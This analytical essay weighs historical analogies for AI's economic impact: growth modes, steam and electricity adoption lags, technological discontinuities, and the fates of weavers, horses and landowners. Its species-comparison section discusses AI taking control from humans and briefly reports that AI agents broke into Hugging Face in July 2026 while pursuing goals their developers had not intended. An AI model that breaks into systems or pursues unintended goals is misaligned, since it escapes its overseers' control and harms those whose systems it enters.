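It is also unclear whether there were separate modes at all. Karnofsky points out in *A note on historical economic growth* that continuous acceleration could have produced the same record. The obvious curve for that is a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a particular date. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola did so in 2004. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow later in the 1960s. *Modeling the human trajectory*,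 published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), observes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that nobody can be sure whether this one will.

Economic theory describes how growth could accelerate again. If AI could do all human work, output would depend only on things people can keep accumulating, such as machines and computers. More output would pay for more machines, which would produce more output. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, also from Coefficient Giving, finds that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth under this assumption. It adds that someone who distrusts the models should still give explosive growth some probability, because growth has sped up before and nobody fully understands why.

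The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the result depends on one number. Suppose that output is proportional to *K*^α, where *K* is the stock of machines, and that the stock is growing by 5% a year. Once there are 1,000 times as many machines, the growth rate is:

- 2.5% if α is 0.9
- 5% if α is 1
- 10% if α is 1.1

Scarce land and raw materials lower α, and new ideas raise it. We can't use the transition from farming to industry to directly measure α in an economy without human workers.

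### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) choose the second class. They mean the title as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so "normal" doesn't mean that AI will have small effects. They reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", an autonomous and potentially superintelligent being.

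*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will take decades, because a technology has to pass through several stages before it changes much. Narayanan's slides on it illustrate the stages with software. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users then make simple apps for themselves, and much later people adapt to the technology, perhaps by expecting software made for each individual. Faster progress at the first stage does not speed up the last by the same amount, because people still have to change their habits, organisations and laws.

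This argument does better than Hanson's at meeting John Norton's demand for a fact that covers both cases. A hospital that buys an AI system has to find out where it fails, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and buyers of earlier technologies faced similar problems. The argument holds as long as people do the adopting, but if AI systems could found and run companies by themselves, those companies would have no old habits to change and few staff to retrain.

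In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a writer who posts as oliviahelens concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The writer thinks AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and cares more about that question than about the labour market. The question is fair, but it is hard to see how anyone would score an answer to it.

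The reply's logical objection is stronger. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor can't conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies just because "impacts arrive gradually". Hanson's model supports this objection. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and in his account a new growth mode can exist on a small scale long before it noticeably affects total growth. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect slow adoption in the 2020s, but it would also be unsurprising early in a new growth mode, so it does little to settle which class is right.

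### A new intelligent species

Comparing AI with a new species raises a worry about who has control, rather than about how quickly people adopt a technology. Humans came to control the habitats of every other ape, mainly because of what they could learn, make and organise. If AI systems become better than people at those things, people might lose control in a similar way.

This class has almost no cases. Neanderthals are a doubtful second case. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, but researchers still dispute how much this was due to competition and how much to climate or the Neanderthals' small numbers, and the two groups also interbred. If only the human takeover counts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next more intelligent arrival a two in three chance of taking control. With no cases at all, the rule gives one in two, so the human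 example adds very little.

The two cases also differ greatly. Evolution gave humans a drive to survive and reproduce, whereas developers choose how to train an AI system and people supply its chips and electricity. These differences weaken the comparison but don't invalidate it, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing something their developers had not intended. The species comparison is a reason to investigate what AI systems try to do, but it is no help in forecasting dates and little help in estimating probabilities.

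### How often do technologies jump?

These classes also disagree about whether AI will arrive suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden advances in other technologies to get a base rate. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump by how many years early it came:

size of jump = (new value − last value) ÷ usual progress per year − years since the last value

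Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, which is a 95-year jump. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

They examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of ten years or more, of which 39 were large. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

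- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that worked at unusually warm temperatures

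Some of these were less revolutionary than they sound. The first cable, in 1858, took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we assume an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we assume a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic trend is closer to how the size of British warships, which the researchers used for comparison, had been growing.

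Other jumps were fairly predictable. By 1919 aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range. The record then jumped to about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace thinks someone watching the trend in rockets could also have foreseen the missile's jump, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. An AI system might likewise improve steadily at planning, coding and checking its work, but become useful for running a project only once it is good enough at all three.

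The study supports several base rates:

| Question about a trend | Rate |
|---|---|
| Did it ever have a large, robust jump? | 32% |
| Will it have one in a given year? | 0.1% |
| Will it have one in the next 20 years, at that yearly rate? | 2% |
| How much of its total progress came from such jumps? | 14% |

The last figure is the most relevant to whether AI will reach human level in a jump. It is higher than the 20-year figure because a large jump spans many levels, so any particular level is more likely to fall within one. But all these rates are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts says in its 2019 notes on methods that its cases are probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, because it searched for them. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. On its assumption that a third of those would pass AI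 Impacts' stricter test, the 32% would fall to 8%.

Jumps were also much more common in trends that measured a product's features, such as a ship's size. These trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none of them had a large jump. The study's two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, had no large jumps either.

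AI could progress quickly without a jump. A measure that doubles every four months grows about 1,000-fold in 40 months while staying on its trend. A ten-year jump in the same measure would be about a billionfold increase. AI could therefore go from well below human ability to well above it in a few years without a jump by AI Impacts' method. Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this was a quick observation, but if it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

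### What people call the outside view

Writers on both sides have cited experiments on the outside view as support. In one, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who made no such plans expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Similarly, students who planned to hand in essays ten days early handed them in one day early, as they had in the past.

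Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, told Hanson that AI has no similar precedent. He thought that past cases need to be almost like repeated draws from the same source to support a forecast, and that people tend to pick an analogy after deciding what it should prove. His later essay, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, calls the resulting argument over which cases to use "reference class tennis". A LessWrong user named taw had grouped belief in a coming intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, and claimed that such beliefs had never come true. Hanson preferred his growth modes. If he had to choose a group, Yudkowsky would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the beginning of human design, but he would rather reason about causes and accept a vague prediction.

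Yudkowsky mainly objected that Hanson had discouraged people from adjusting the estimate with further arguments. Hanson replied that this was unfair, since he had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He thought that "intelligence" and "self-improving" were also abstractions, and asked how well people had predicted things by using them.

Both have a point. The outside view works for essays because an essay due next month is much like the last three. The invention of farming has little in common with software, so the outside view's success with essays doesn't support Hanson's estimate of two weeks. But causal reasoning about AI also has a poor record, including Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast, and vague predictions are harder to prove wrong.

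In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo objects to the term and lists eight things people have called an outside view, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He found Cotra's forecast from the human brain described as both an outside view and an inside view. He thinks only about 20% of uses involve an actual reference class, so other methods benefit from the good reputation of reference classes without having been tested in the same way. He recommends naming the method instead. For example, he would call a comparison of AI to a new species an analogy, because the sample is small and the likeness is loose.

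A critical reviewer replied that people also misuse the word "truth", but nobody should ban it. Another reader still used the two terms to distinguish looking at patterns from looking at mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's model an outside view had made it sound stronger than it was. Kokotajlo stood by his proposal, though he called the reviewer's milder version very sensible. The milder version would be enough for comparisons with industry, since a forecaster who has to write "I am comparing AI with electricity because..." has to give a reason that others can check.

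### "Making AI Inevitable"

The political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini think disagreements like these are mostly about history and philosophy rather than technology. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), they divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Each side has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely. Strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully forecast technology so far ahead.

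They argue that everyone in the debate has to answer three questions, explicitly or implicitly. Can intelligence be non-biological, and would we recognise it? How far back and how far ahead is it reasonable to look? Will technology speed up, grow steadily or stagnate? The answer to the third depends on whether innovations appear faster than bottlenecks, which are unsolved problems in one area that hold back others.

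Forecasts based on growth curves have failed in both directions. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such forecasts, prefers S-curves, which rise slowly, then quickly, and then level off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72%, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. In both cases, as in Hanson's, the forecast depended largely on which curve the forecaster chose.

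Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of proof, because they must defend non-biological intelligence, long historical patterns and continuing exponential progress. This is fair to Ray Kurzweil, who extends a law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang. But someone who only thinks AGI is fairly likely has less to defend, since progress would only need to continue until it reached AGI. That person could also rely on recent evidence about AI without taking a view on the last ten thousand years.

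They also warn that this belief can help bring AGI about. Companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable have a strong reason to race for it, so a forecast of AGI can change the outcome, unlike a forecast of an eclipse.

Fisher and Severini say that scientific proof can't settle any of the three questions, but that evidence is relevant to the third. They cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep progress steady. A technology that quadrupled the effective effort at once would offset 26 years of decline. Electricity and the internet helped researchers, but people still did the research. If AI could take over the research, that would be a more serious break with precedent than fast adoption.

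### AI that does AI research

The best place to look for this break is inside AI companies, whose work is largely writing software and running experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported no sustained doubling in the pace of development.

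The two results are compatible. Suppose that AI takes over part of a project and finishes it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share taken over)

| Share of the work that AI takes over | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99.3% | 144 times |

The formula is too simple, because AI also helps with work it doesn't lead, and people can use the time they save to run more experiments. This may partly explain why METR's outside assessment found a larger acceleration at Anthropic, by a factor of 1.9, though METR measured scores on a capability index rather than hours of work.

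An acceleration of 1.9 times is large by the standards of ordinary technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity gives no particular reason to expect it. But it is much smaller than the 144-fold speed-up between farming and industry. The last row of the table shows what AI would have to do to match that. If people still had to do even 1% of the work at their old speed, the speed-up could not exceed 100 times. METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them, which suggests that choosing what to study and judging the results could be among the last tasks that people hand over to AI.

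Faster AI research would also have to speed up the rest of the economy before Hanson's comparison applied. A laboratory can copy a program in seconds, but people still have to build power stations, test drugs on patients and mine copper. The general-purpose technologies are therefore the better class for forecasts about the next several years, while people still do most of this work and decide what to buy. Hanson's class would deserve more weight if AI began to lead most research and the pace of progress rose several-fold. If AI's share of research reaches 90% and the pace still hasn't doubled, the case for treating AI like electricity will be much stronger.

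## Do steam, electricity and mechanised weaving predict how AI will spread and whom it will affect?

Steam and electricity are the usual models for how a general-purpose technology spreads. Both took decades to raise productivity, the amount each worker produces. Anyone who thinks AI is the same kind of technology can use those delays to forecast when it will raise productivity, and start checking that forecast. Industrial history also suggests predictions about who will gain or lose from AI, since some groups lost their livelihoods or power while others gained.

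### How much steam added to growth

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to British productivity growth between 1760 and 1910. He used growth accounting, which divides an economy's growth among its sources. Steam could contribute in two ways:

contribution of steam = (steam's share of national income × growth in steam power per worker) + yearly saving from cheaper steam power

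The first part is the gain from giving each worker more engines to work with. Steam's share of national income, which is the share that engine owners earned from their engines, serves as a measure of how much the engines added to output. The second part is the gain from getting the same power for less money.

Between 1870 and 1910, stationary steam engines accounted for 2.2% of Britain's national income, and steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The yearly cost of one horsepower also fell, from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower by 1910, so the lower cost saved nearly £38 million a year, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, that saving adds 0.05 points of growth a year, bringing steam's total contribution to 0.14 points a year.

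Crafts made a similar calculation for railways. These are his results, in percentage points of growth a year:

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth during the classic industrial revolution. Its contribution was largest over a twenty-year period that began about 80 years after Watt's patent of 1769. The published version of *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts the peak about a hundred years after the patent, at the end of that period.

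The delay was mostly due to cost. In a Manchester textile mill, one steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and in 1830 waterwheels still supplied as much of Britain's power as steam did. Watt's engine used about 12.5 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour. High-pressure engines cut that to about 5 pounds by mid-century, but they didn't pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power.

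Growth accounting doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without steam, because people would have invested their money in something else. Crafts also left out indirect benefits, such as those manufacturers got from clustering in cities. He thinks these came mostly after 1850 too, so his conclusion about the timing of steam's effect is more secure than his estimates of its size.

### Why electric motors took so long

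Electricity took about half as long. The economic historian Paul David (1990) noted that around 1900, two decades after Edison's first power stations, electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half.

David's main explanation was that factory owners already had serviceable buildings and machines, designed for steam or water power. Suppose an old steam-driven factory costs $100,000 a year to run. A new electric one would cost $75,000 a year to run plus $40,000 in interest and depreciation, or $115,000 in all. The owner has already paid for the old factory, so it makes sense to keep it. When it wears out, a new steam-driven factory would cost $100,000 a year to run plus $35,000 in interest and depreciation, or $135,000, so the owner builds the electric one. On these invented figures, electricity is the cheaper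 choice for a new factory from the start, but it spreads only as fast as old factories wear out.

Many early electric factories also gained little. In a steam-powered factory, the engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried its motion to the machines below. Owners at first replaced the engine with a large motor, or used several motors to drive shorter shafts that each served a group of machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the shift to a separate motor for each machine, which took until about 1930. Separate motors saved some energy, but the greater benefit was that owners could put machines wherever the work needed them. They could build light, single-storey factories in which materials moved in a line, and could alter one department without stopping the rest.

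The gains were large when they came. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) reports that American factories' output relative to their labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 broad industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s, and scarcer labour was another. Before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year had been moving to the United States. The war and then new laws stopped most of them, and the hourly pay of industrial workers, relative to prices, rose to 50–70% above its level of a decade earlier. Employers became more selective and kept workers for longer. David and Wright think electrification and these changes in the labour market reinforced each other, so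 the surge is an uncertain guide to what a new technology can do by itself.

### What this predicts about AI

The delays in steam and electricity suggest that AI will take decades to raise productivity substantially, and that the gains will arrive only after organisations change how they work. The predicted date depends on the starting date. If the count starts with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the 40-year delay for electricity gives 2062 and the 80-year delay for steam gives 2102. If it starts with the Dartmouth project of 1956, the dates are 1996 and 2036. Crafts has the same problem with steam, since Newcomen's engine was 57 years old when Watt patented his improvement.

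The delays have also become shorter. David wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and he expected them to follow the dynamo. His forecast was fairly good. In estimates that Crafts reproduces, computers and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, already more than steam ever added in Britain, and 1.79 points between 1996 and 2001. This surge came about 25 years after the first microprocessor. David's analogy was less accurate about how long the surge would last. It faded within a decade, whereas the faster growth that began in the 1920s lasted into the 1970s.

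Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, applied this history to AI and again emphasised the delays. According to the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, he attributed them to gradual improvements in the technology and its price, and to the time organisations need to adapt. AI has improved and fallen in price much faster than steam did. Most firms also already own the computers and internet connections that AI needs, so they don't have to replace equipment as factories did when they removed their drive shafts to electrify.

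### Use has spread faster than profits

Individuals took up AI far faster than mill owners took up steam. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023, a year after launch, and 800 million in October 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. These people needed little money and no one's permission to start, and someone who only asked for a recipe that week would count as a user.

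Firms have been slower to adopt AI, although a change in the best American survey makes the trend easy to misread. In the autumn of 2025, about 10% of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, including work such as marketing and accounts, and the share rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. Under the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

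Technologies often spread along an S-curve, on which the odds of use (users divided by non-users) grow by a constant percentage each year. The odds of a firm using AI went from 18/82, or 0.22, to 22/78, or 0.28. If they keep growing at that rate, half of American firms will use AI by about the start of 2030. Electric motors' share of power went from 5% to 50% in twenty years, so the logarithm of the odds rose by about 0.15 a year. For AI it is rising by about 0.38 a year, or two and a half times as fast. This comparison probably overstates how much faster AI is spreading, because a firm counts as a user if it does one small thing with AI, whereas the figures for motors measure how much of the power was electric. Two survey readings are also weak evidence for a curve.

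Evidence on profits fits David's account better. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) finds that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else may be at the same stage as a factory that bought a large electric motor but kept its shafts.

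Profits are an imperfect measure of productivity, though. If every company in an industry cuts its costs with AI, competition can push prices down until none of them earns more than before, even though each worker produces more. Something similar happened in cotton, where prices fell a long way. Managers answering a survey may also not know how AI has affected their profits.

The steam and electricity precedents were a poor guide to how fast people would start using AI, at least if any use counts, but so far a roughly accurate one to how long results would take. A better test will be whether productivity speeds up across most industries at once, as it did in the 1920s. If that happened before firms had reorganised much, David's explanation would not apply to AI.

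### Weavers, horses and landowners

Three other comparisons concern who gains and who loses. Each needs something different to be true of AI.

| Group | What happened to them | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | Pay collapsed for decades, but wages across the economy eventually rose | It removes tasks faster than new ones appear, and people have few other jobs to go to |
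| Working horses | Demand for them grew throughout the nineteenth century, then almost disappeared | It can do every job for less than a person needs to live on |
| Landowners | They grew richer but lost their dominance to industrialists | The new wealth goes mainly to someone other than today's owners |

### The weavers' boom and collapse

Spinning machines at first made British weavers better off. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours early in the eighteenth century, but only 300 by about 1795. The cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and between about 1780 and 1800 a handloom weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

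Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 in 1820. They also cite a parliamentary committee's calculation that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Yet the number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 and was still at least 200,000 in the early 1830s.

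The power loom, which Acemoglu and Johnson blame for the fall in pay, was decisive after 1820 but can't explain all of the earlier fall. In 1813 Britain had 212,000 handloom weavers and only 2,400 power looms, which were not much faster than handlooms. Yet by 1815 the average pay of all cotton workers was already a quarter lower than in 1806. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so thousands of people crowded into it, including spinners who had lost their work to machines. The trade therefore had too many workers even before the power loom spread.

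The weavers had few other jobs to turn to. Weaving factories employed only about 11,000 workers in 1820, and many weavers hated the idea of factory discipline. No other industry was growing fast enough to absorb them. Workers also had little power to demand a share of the gains, since fewer than one man in ten could vote and the law barred workers from bargaining together. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, this changed mainly after 1850, when railways and heavy industry created new kinds of work in design, repair, maintenance and offices. More men gained the vote, and trade unions became stronger.

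They expect AI to help workers if it creates new tasks, and to hurt them if companies use it mainly to replace or monitor staff. They are describing how AI could affect workers more than predicting what it will do, because they think people can choose which kind of AI to build. The weavers' history is also a reason to watch jobs that are easy to enter. If AI takes over office work and the displaced workers all try to become delivery drivers, drivers' pay could fall long before anyone builds a good driverless van.

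### Did wages really stand still?

Historians don't seriously dispute that weavers lost out, but they disagree about how everyone else fared. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while average real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845.

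Allen explains both the pause in wage growth and the later rise with one model. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit roughly doubled, from about 10% to over 20%. Owners invested much of their profit in more machines and buildings. Once there was enough capital to go with the new technology, wages rose along with output. The pause therefore helped finance industrialisation in Britain, and its end didn't depend on new laws or kinder employers.

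Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes this with newer estimates of national output. He finds that output per worker rose by about 16% between 1770 and 1820 and real wages by about 12%, a much smaller gap. He also finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44%. Profits also took a larger share, at the expense of land rents.

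The disagreement is partly about which prices to use. Suppose wages rise by 10% while the price of what the country produces falls by 10%, mainly because cotton cloth has become cheap. If food and rent cost the same and make up nearly all of a worker's spending, the worker can buy about 10% more. But labour has become 22% more expensive relative to what it produces (1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.22). Labour's share of income can therefore stay steady while living standards rise much more slowly than output per worker. The same could happen if AI makes software and legal documents cheap but doesn't make housing cheaper.

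Crafts concludes that the industrial revolution is a poor model for the fear that AI will enrich owners at workers' expense. He seems more reliable than Allen on labour's share, because he could use a measure of prices that didn't exist when Allen was writing. But both find that average living standards improved very slowly for two generations, and an average can stay stable even when a couple of hundred thousand weavers are ruined.

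### Young workers since 2022

The best evidence of harm to a particular group of workers today comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found no sign of widespread job losses, but employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

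Remote work is a rival explanation. Many of the jobs that AI can help with can be done from home, and beginners are harder to train when their colleagues are somewhere else. An employer with a scattered team might therefore prefer to hire someone with experience even if AI didn't exist. The timing counts somewhat against this, since remote work took off in 2020 and the gap opened about two and a half years later, but the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could have hidden the effect for a while. In their 2025 paper, the Stanford group still found a gap after leaving out jobs that people can do from home, which is better evidence for the AI explanation than the timing is. Higher interest rates and the end of overhiring at technology companies may also have contributed.

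Even if AI caused the whole gap, these workers have fared differently from the weavers, who stayed in their trade while their pay collapsed. In the 2025 study, employment of young workers fell but pay changed little. Firms seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than paying them less, so the harm falls on people who are not hired. Freelancers paid by the piece are closer to the weavers. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) found that after ChatGPT's launch, freelancers in affected fields such as writing got about 2% fewer jobs a month on one large platform and earned about 5% less. These losses are small compared with the weavers', but the study covers only the first few months.

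### When horses stopped being worth their feed

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief feared that human labour would permanently lose its importance, much as horses had on farms after tractors arrived. The United States had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960.

Gregory Clark explains in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that employers would always have kept using horses at some wage, but after the petrol engine that wage no longer covered their feed. The same could happen to people. If a clerk can process five insurance claims an hour and software costs $8 a claim, an employer will pay the clerk up to $40 an hour. If the software's price falls to 50 cents a claim, the most the clerk can earn from claims is $2.50 an hour, which is too little to live on in a rich country.

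The comparison with horses assumes that AI can do whatever other work the clerk might turn to, just as cheaply. A horse could pull, carry and turn a mill, and engines eventually did all three. People can do far more, and when machines make one part of a job cheap, the parts that still need a person can become more valuable. Present AI is well short of replacing people this broadly. Even the leading models could not fully handle the everyday work of Epoch AI's staff, and most physical work remains out of reach.

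But the horses' history also shows that strong demand can be temporary. Steam increased the demand for horses because railways needed them to haul goods to and from stations, and the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Their numbers fell only when a second machine could do the work that steam had left to them. Weavers had a similar boom after spinning was mechanised and before weaving was. So if AI creates many jobs for people who check its work, that will be little guide to what happens once AI can do the checking.

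People also differ from horses in ways unrelated to their work. They vote, own property, and sometimes prefer to buy from another person. A country could still support its citizens if wages collapsed, provided the citizens kept control of what the machines produced.

### Would owning the machines be enough?

Some people hope that humanity could live off its investments, as landowners once lived off their tenants. The history of those landowners is not very encouraging. In eighteenth-century Britain they held most of the country's wealth and dominated Parliament, but manufacturers and financiers overtook them as industry grew.

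One explanation is that the valuable kind of property changed. Land had been the main form of wealth for centuries, but factories earned far more per acre than farms. Landowners knew what a field would yield but couldn't predict a mill's earnings, so they couldn't charge the mill's owner the full value of the land. Much of the gain went to newcomers, many of whom started small and reinvested their profits. Landowners couldn't have bought a share of every new business either, because the best ones often didn't sell shares. Similarly, stock market investors couldn't buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic directly during most of those companies' growth, though they could own a little of each through Microsoft, Amazon or Alphabet.

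Small losses in a group's share of wealth can add up. If a group owns everything at the start and loses 1% of its share to newcomers in each round of investment, it will own half after 69 rounds. If it loses 10% each time, it will own less than half after seven. Faster growth would shorten the time between rounds. This arithmetic assumes that the group never regains any of what it loses, but some wealth did return to landowners, whose sons married manufacturers' daughters and who collected royalties on coal and rents from growing cities.

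Allen finds that rents took a shrinking share of national income throughout the nineteenth century, but that the real rent of land rose slowly until late in the century. Landowners therefore grew richer even as their relative economic importance declined. The historian W. D. Rubinstein estimated that they still made up more than half of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880. Their influence over policy weakened earlier, when Parliament repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846. Cheap American wheat cut into their incomes from the 1870s.

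The comparison with landowners displaced by industrialists would apply to humanity as a whole only if AI systems earned money and kept it. Industrialists could do that because the law let them own property. In 2026 AI systems cannot legally own anything, and whatever they earn belongs to a person or a company. If that remains so, the counterparts of the industrialists will be the shareholders and managers of AI companies, and the question will be how the gains are divided among people. Shareholders may still lack full control, because they already find it hard to supervise human managers and would know even less about a company that AI systems ran at high speed. But industrial history has no case in which machines took over the property, so the landowners' example shows only that one group of people may displace another.

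### Is the transition usually bad?

A 2026 essay on LessWrong generalises from cases like these, arguing that although technology has improved life in the long run, the largest changes harmed most of the people who lived through them. Early farmers ate worse, worked longer and caught more diseases than foragers. Early factory towns were crowded and unhealthy, and deaths rose, especially among children. The essay's other examples are writing, metalworking, and electricity with computing. It suggests that technologies which help organise people or production tend to benefit the powerful first. Vaccines and sanitation are exceptions because they directly provide something people need.

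Evidence from the towns supports Acemoglu and Johnson's account of the industrial revolution well. They cite a district of Manchester where 33 privies served more than 7,000 people. But their essay also claims that over a third of the British population worked in factories in 1840, which is much too high. Most people in manufacturing still worked at home or in small workshops.

One reader of the essay objected that big cities had been deadly since Roman times and that children had always worked, so industry continued some old evils rather than creating them. The same reader thought that electricity and the telephone had spread much more smoothly than steam, and the author partly agreed. Another pointed out that farming allowed far more people to live, which an average doesn't show. The author replied that this is little comfort to people whose own lives get worse. A third suggested that modern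 institutions could manage the change better, as Norway has managed its oil. The author answered that oil makes up less of Norway's economy than of the economies it has damaged, but accepted that regulation had ended some of the worst abuses of early industry.

Assessing the objection about old evils requires an estimate of what would have happened without the industrial revolution, and Crafts gives a rough one. Britain's population grew very fast after 1770. He calculates that, on earlier patterns, this growth would have lowered real wages by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by about 12%. Average workers may therefore have been better off than they would have been without the industrial revolution, although weavers and many people in the new towns were not.

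The essay's sample is also weak. ChatGPT listed the five technologies and then made the case against each in reply to what the author admits was a leading question. The author also puts the bad period at about 10,000 years for farming and 100 for industry, and speculates that for AI it might be a single terrible year. This extrapolates from two data points, both of which depend on when one decides that things had improved.

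Its author forecasts that if people have reached a moderately good future with superhuman AI by 2040, the odds are two to one that they will widely agree there was a period when AI did more harm than good. This modest forecast could easily be right, but it would be hard to score. Economic historians with wage records and price indexes still can't agree whether British workers gained or lost before 1840.
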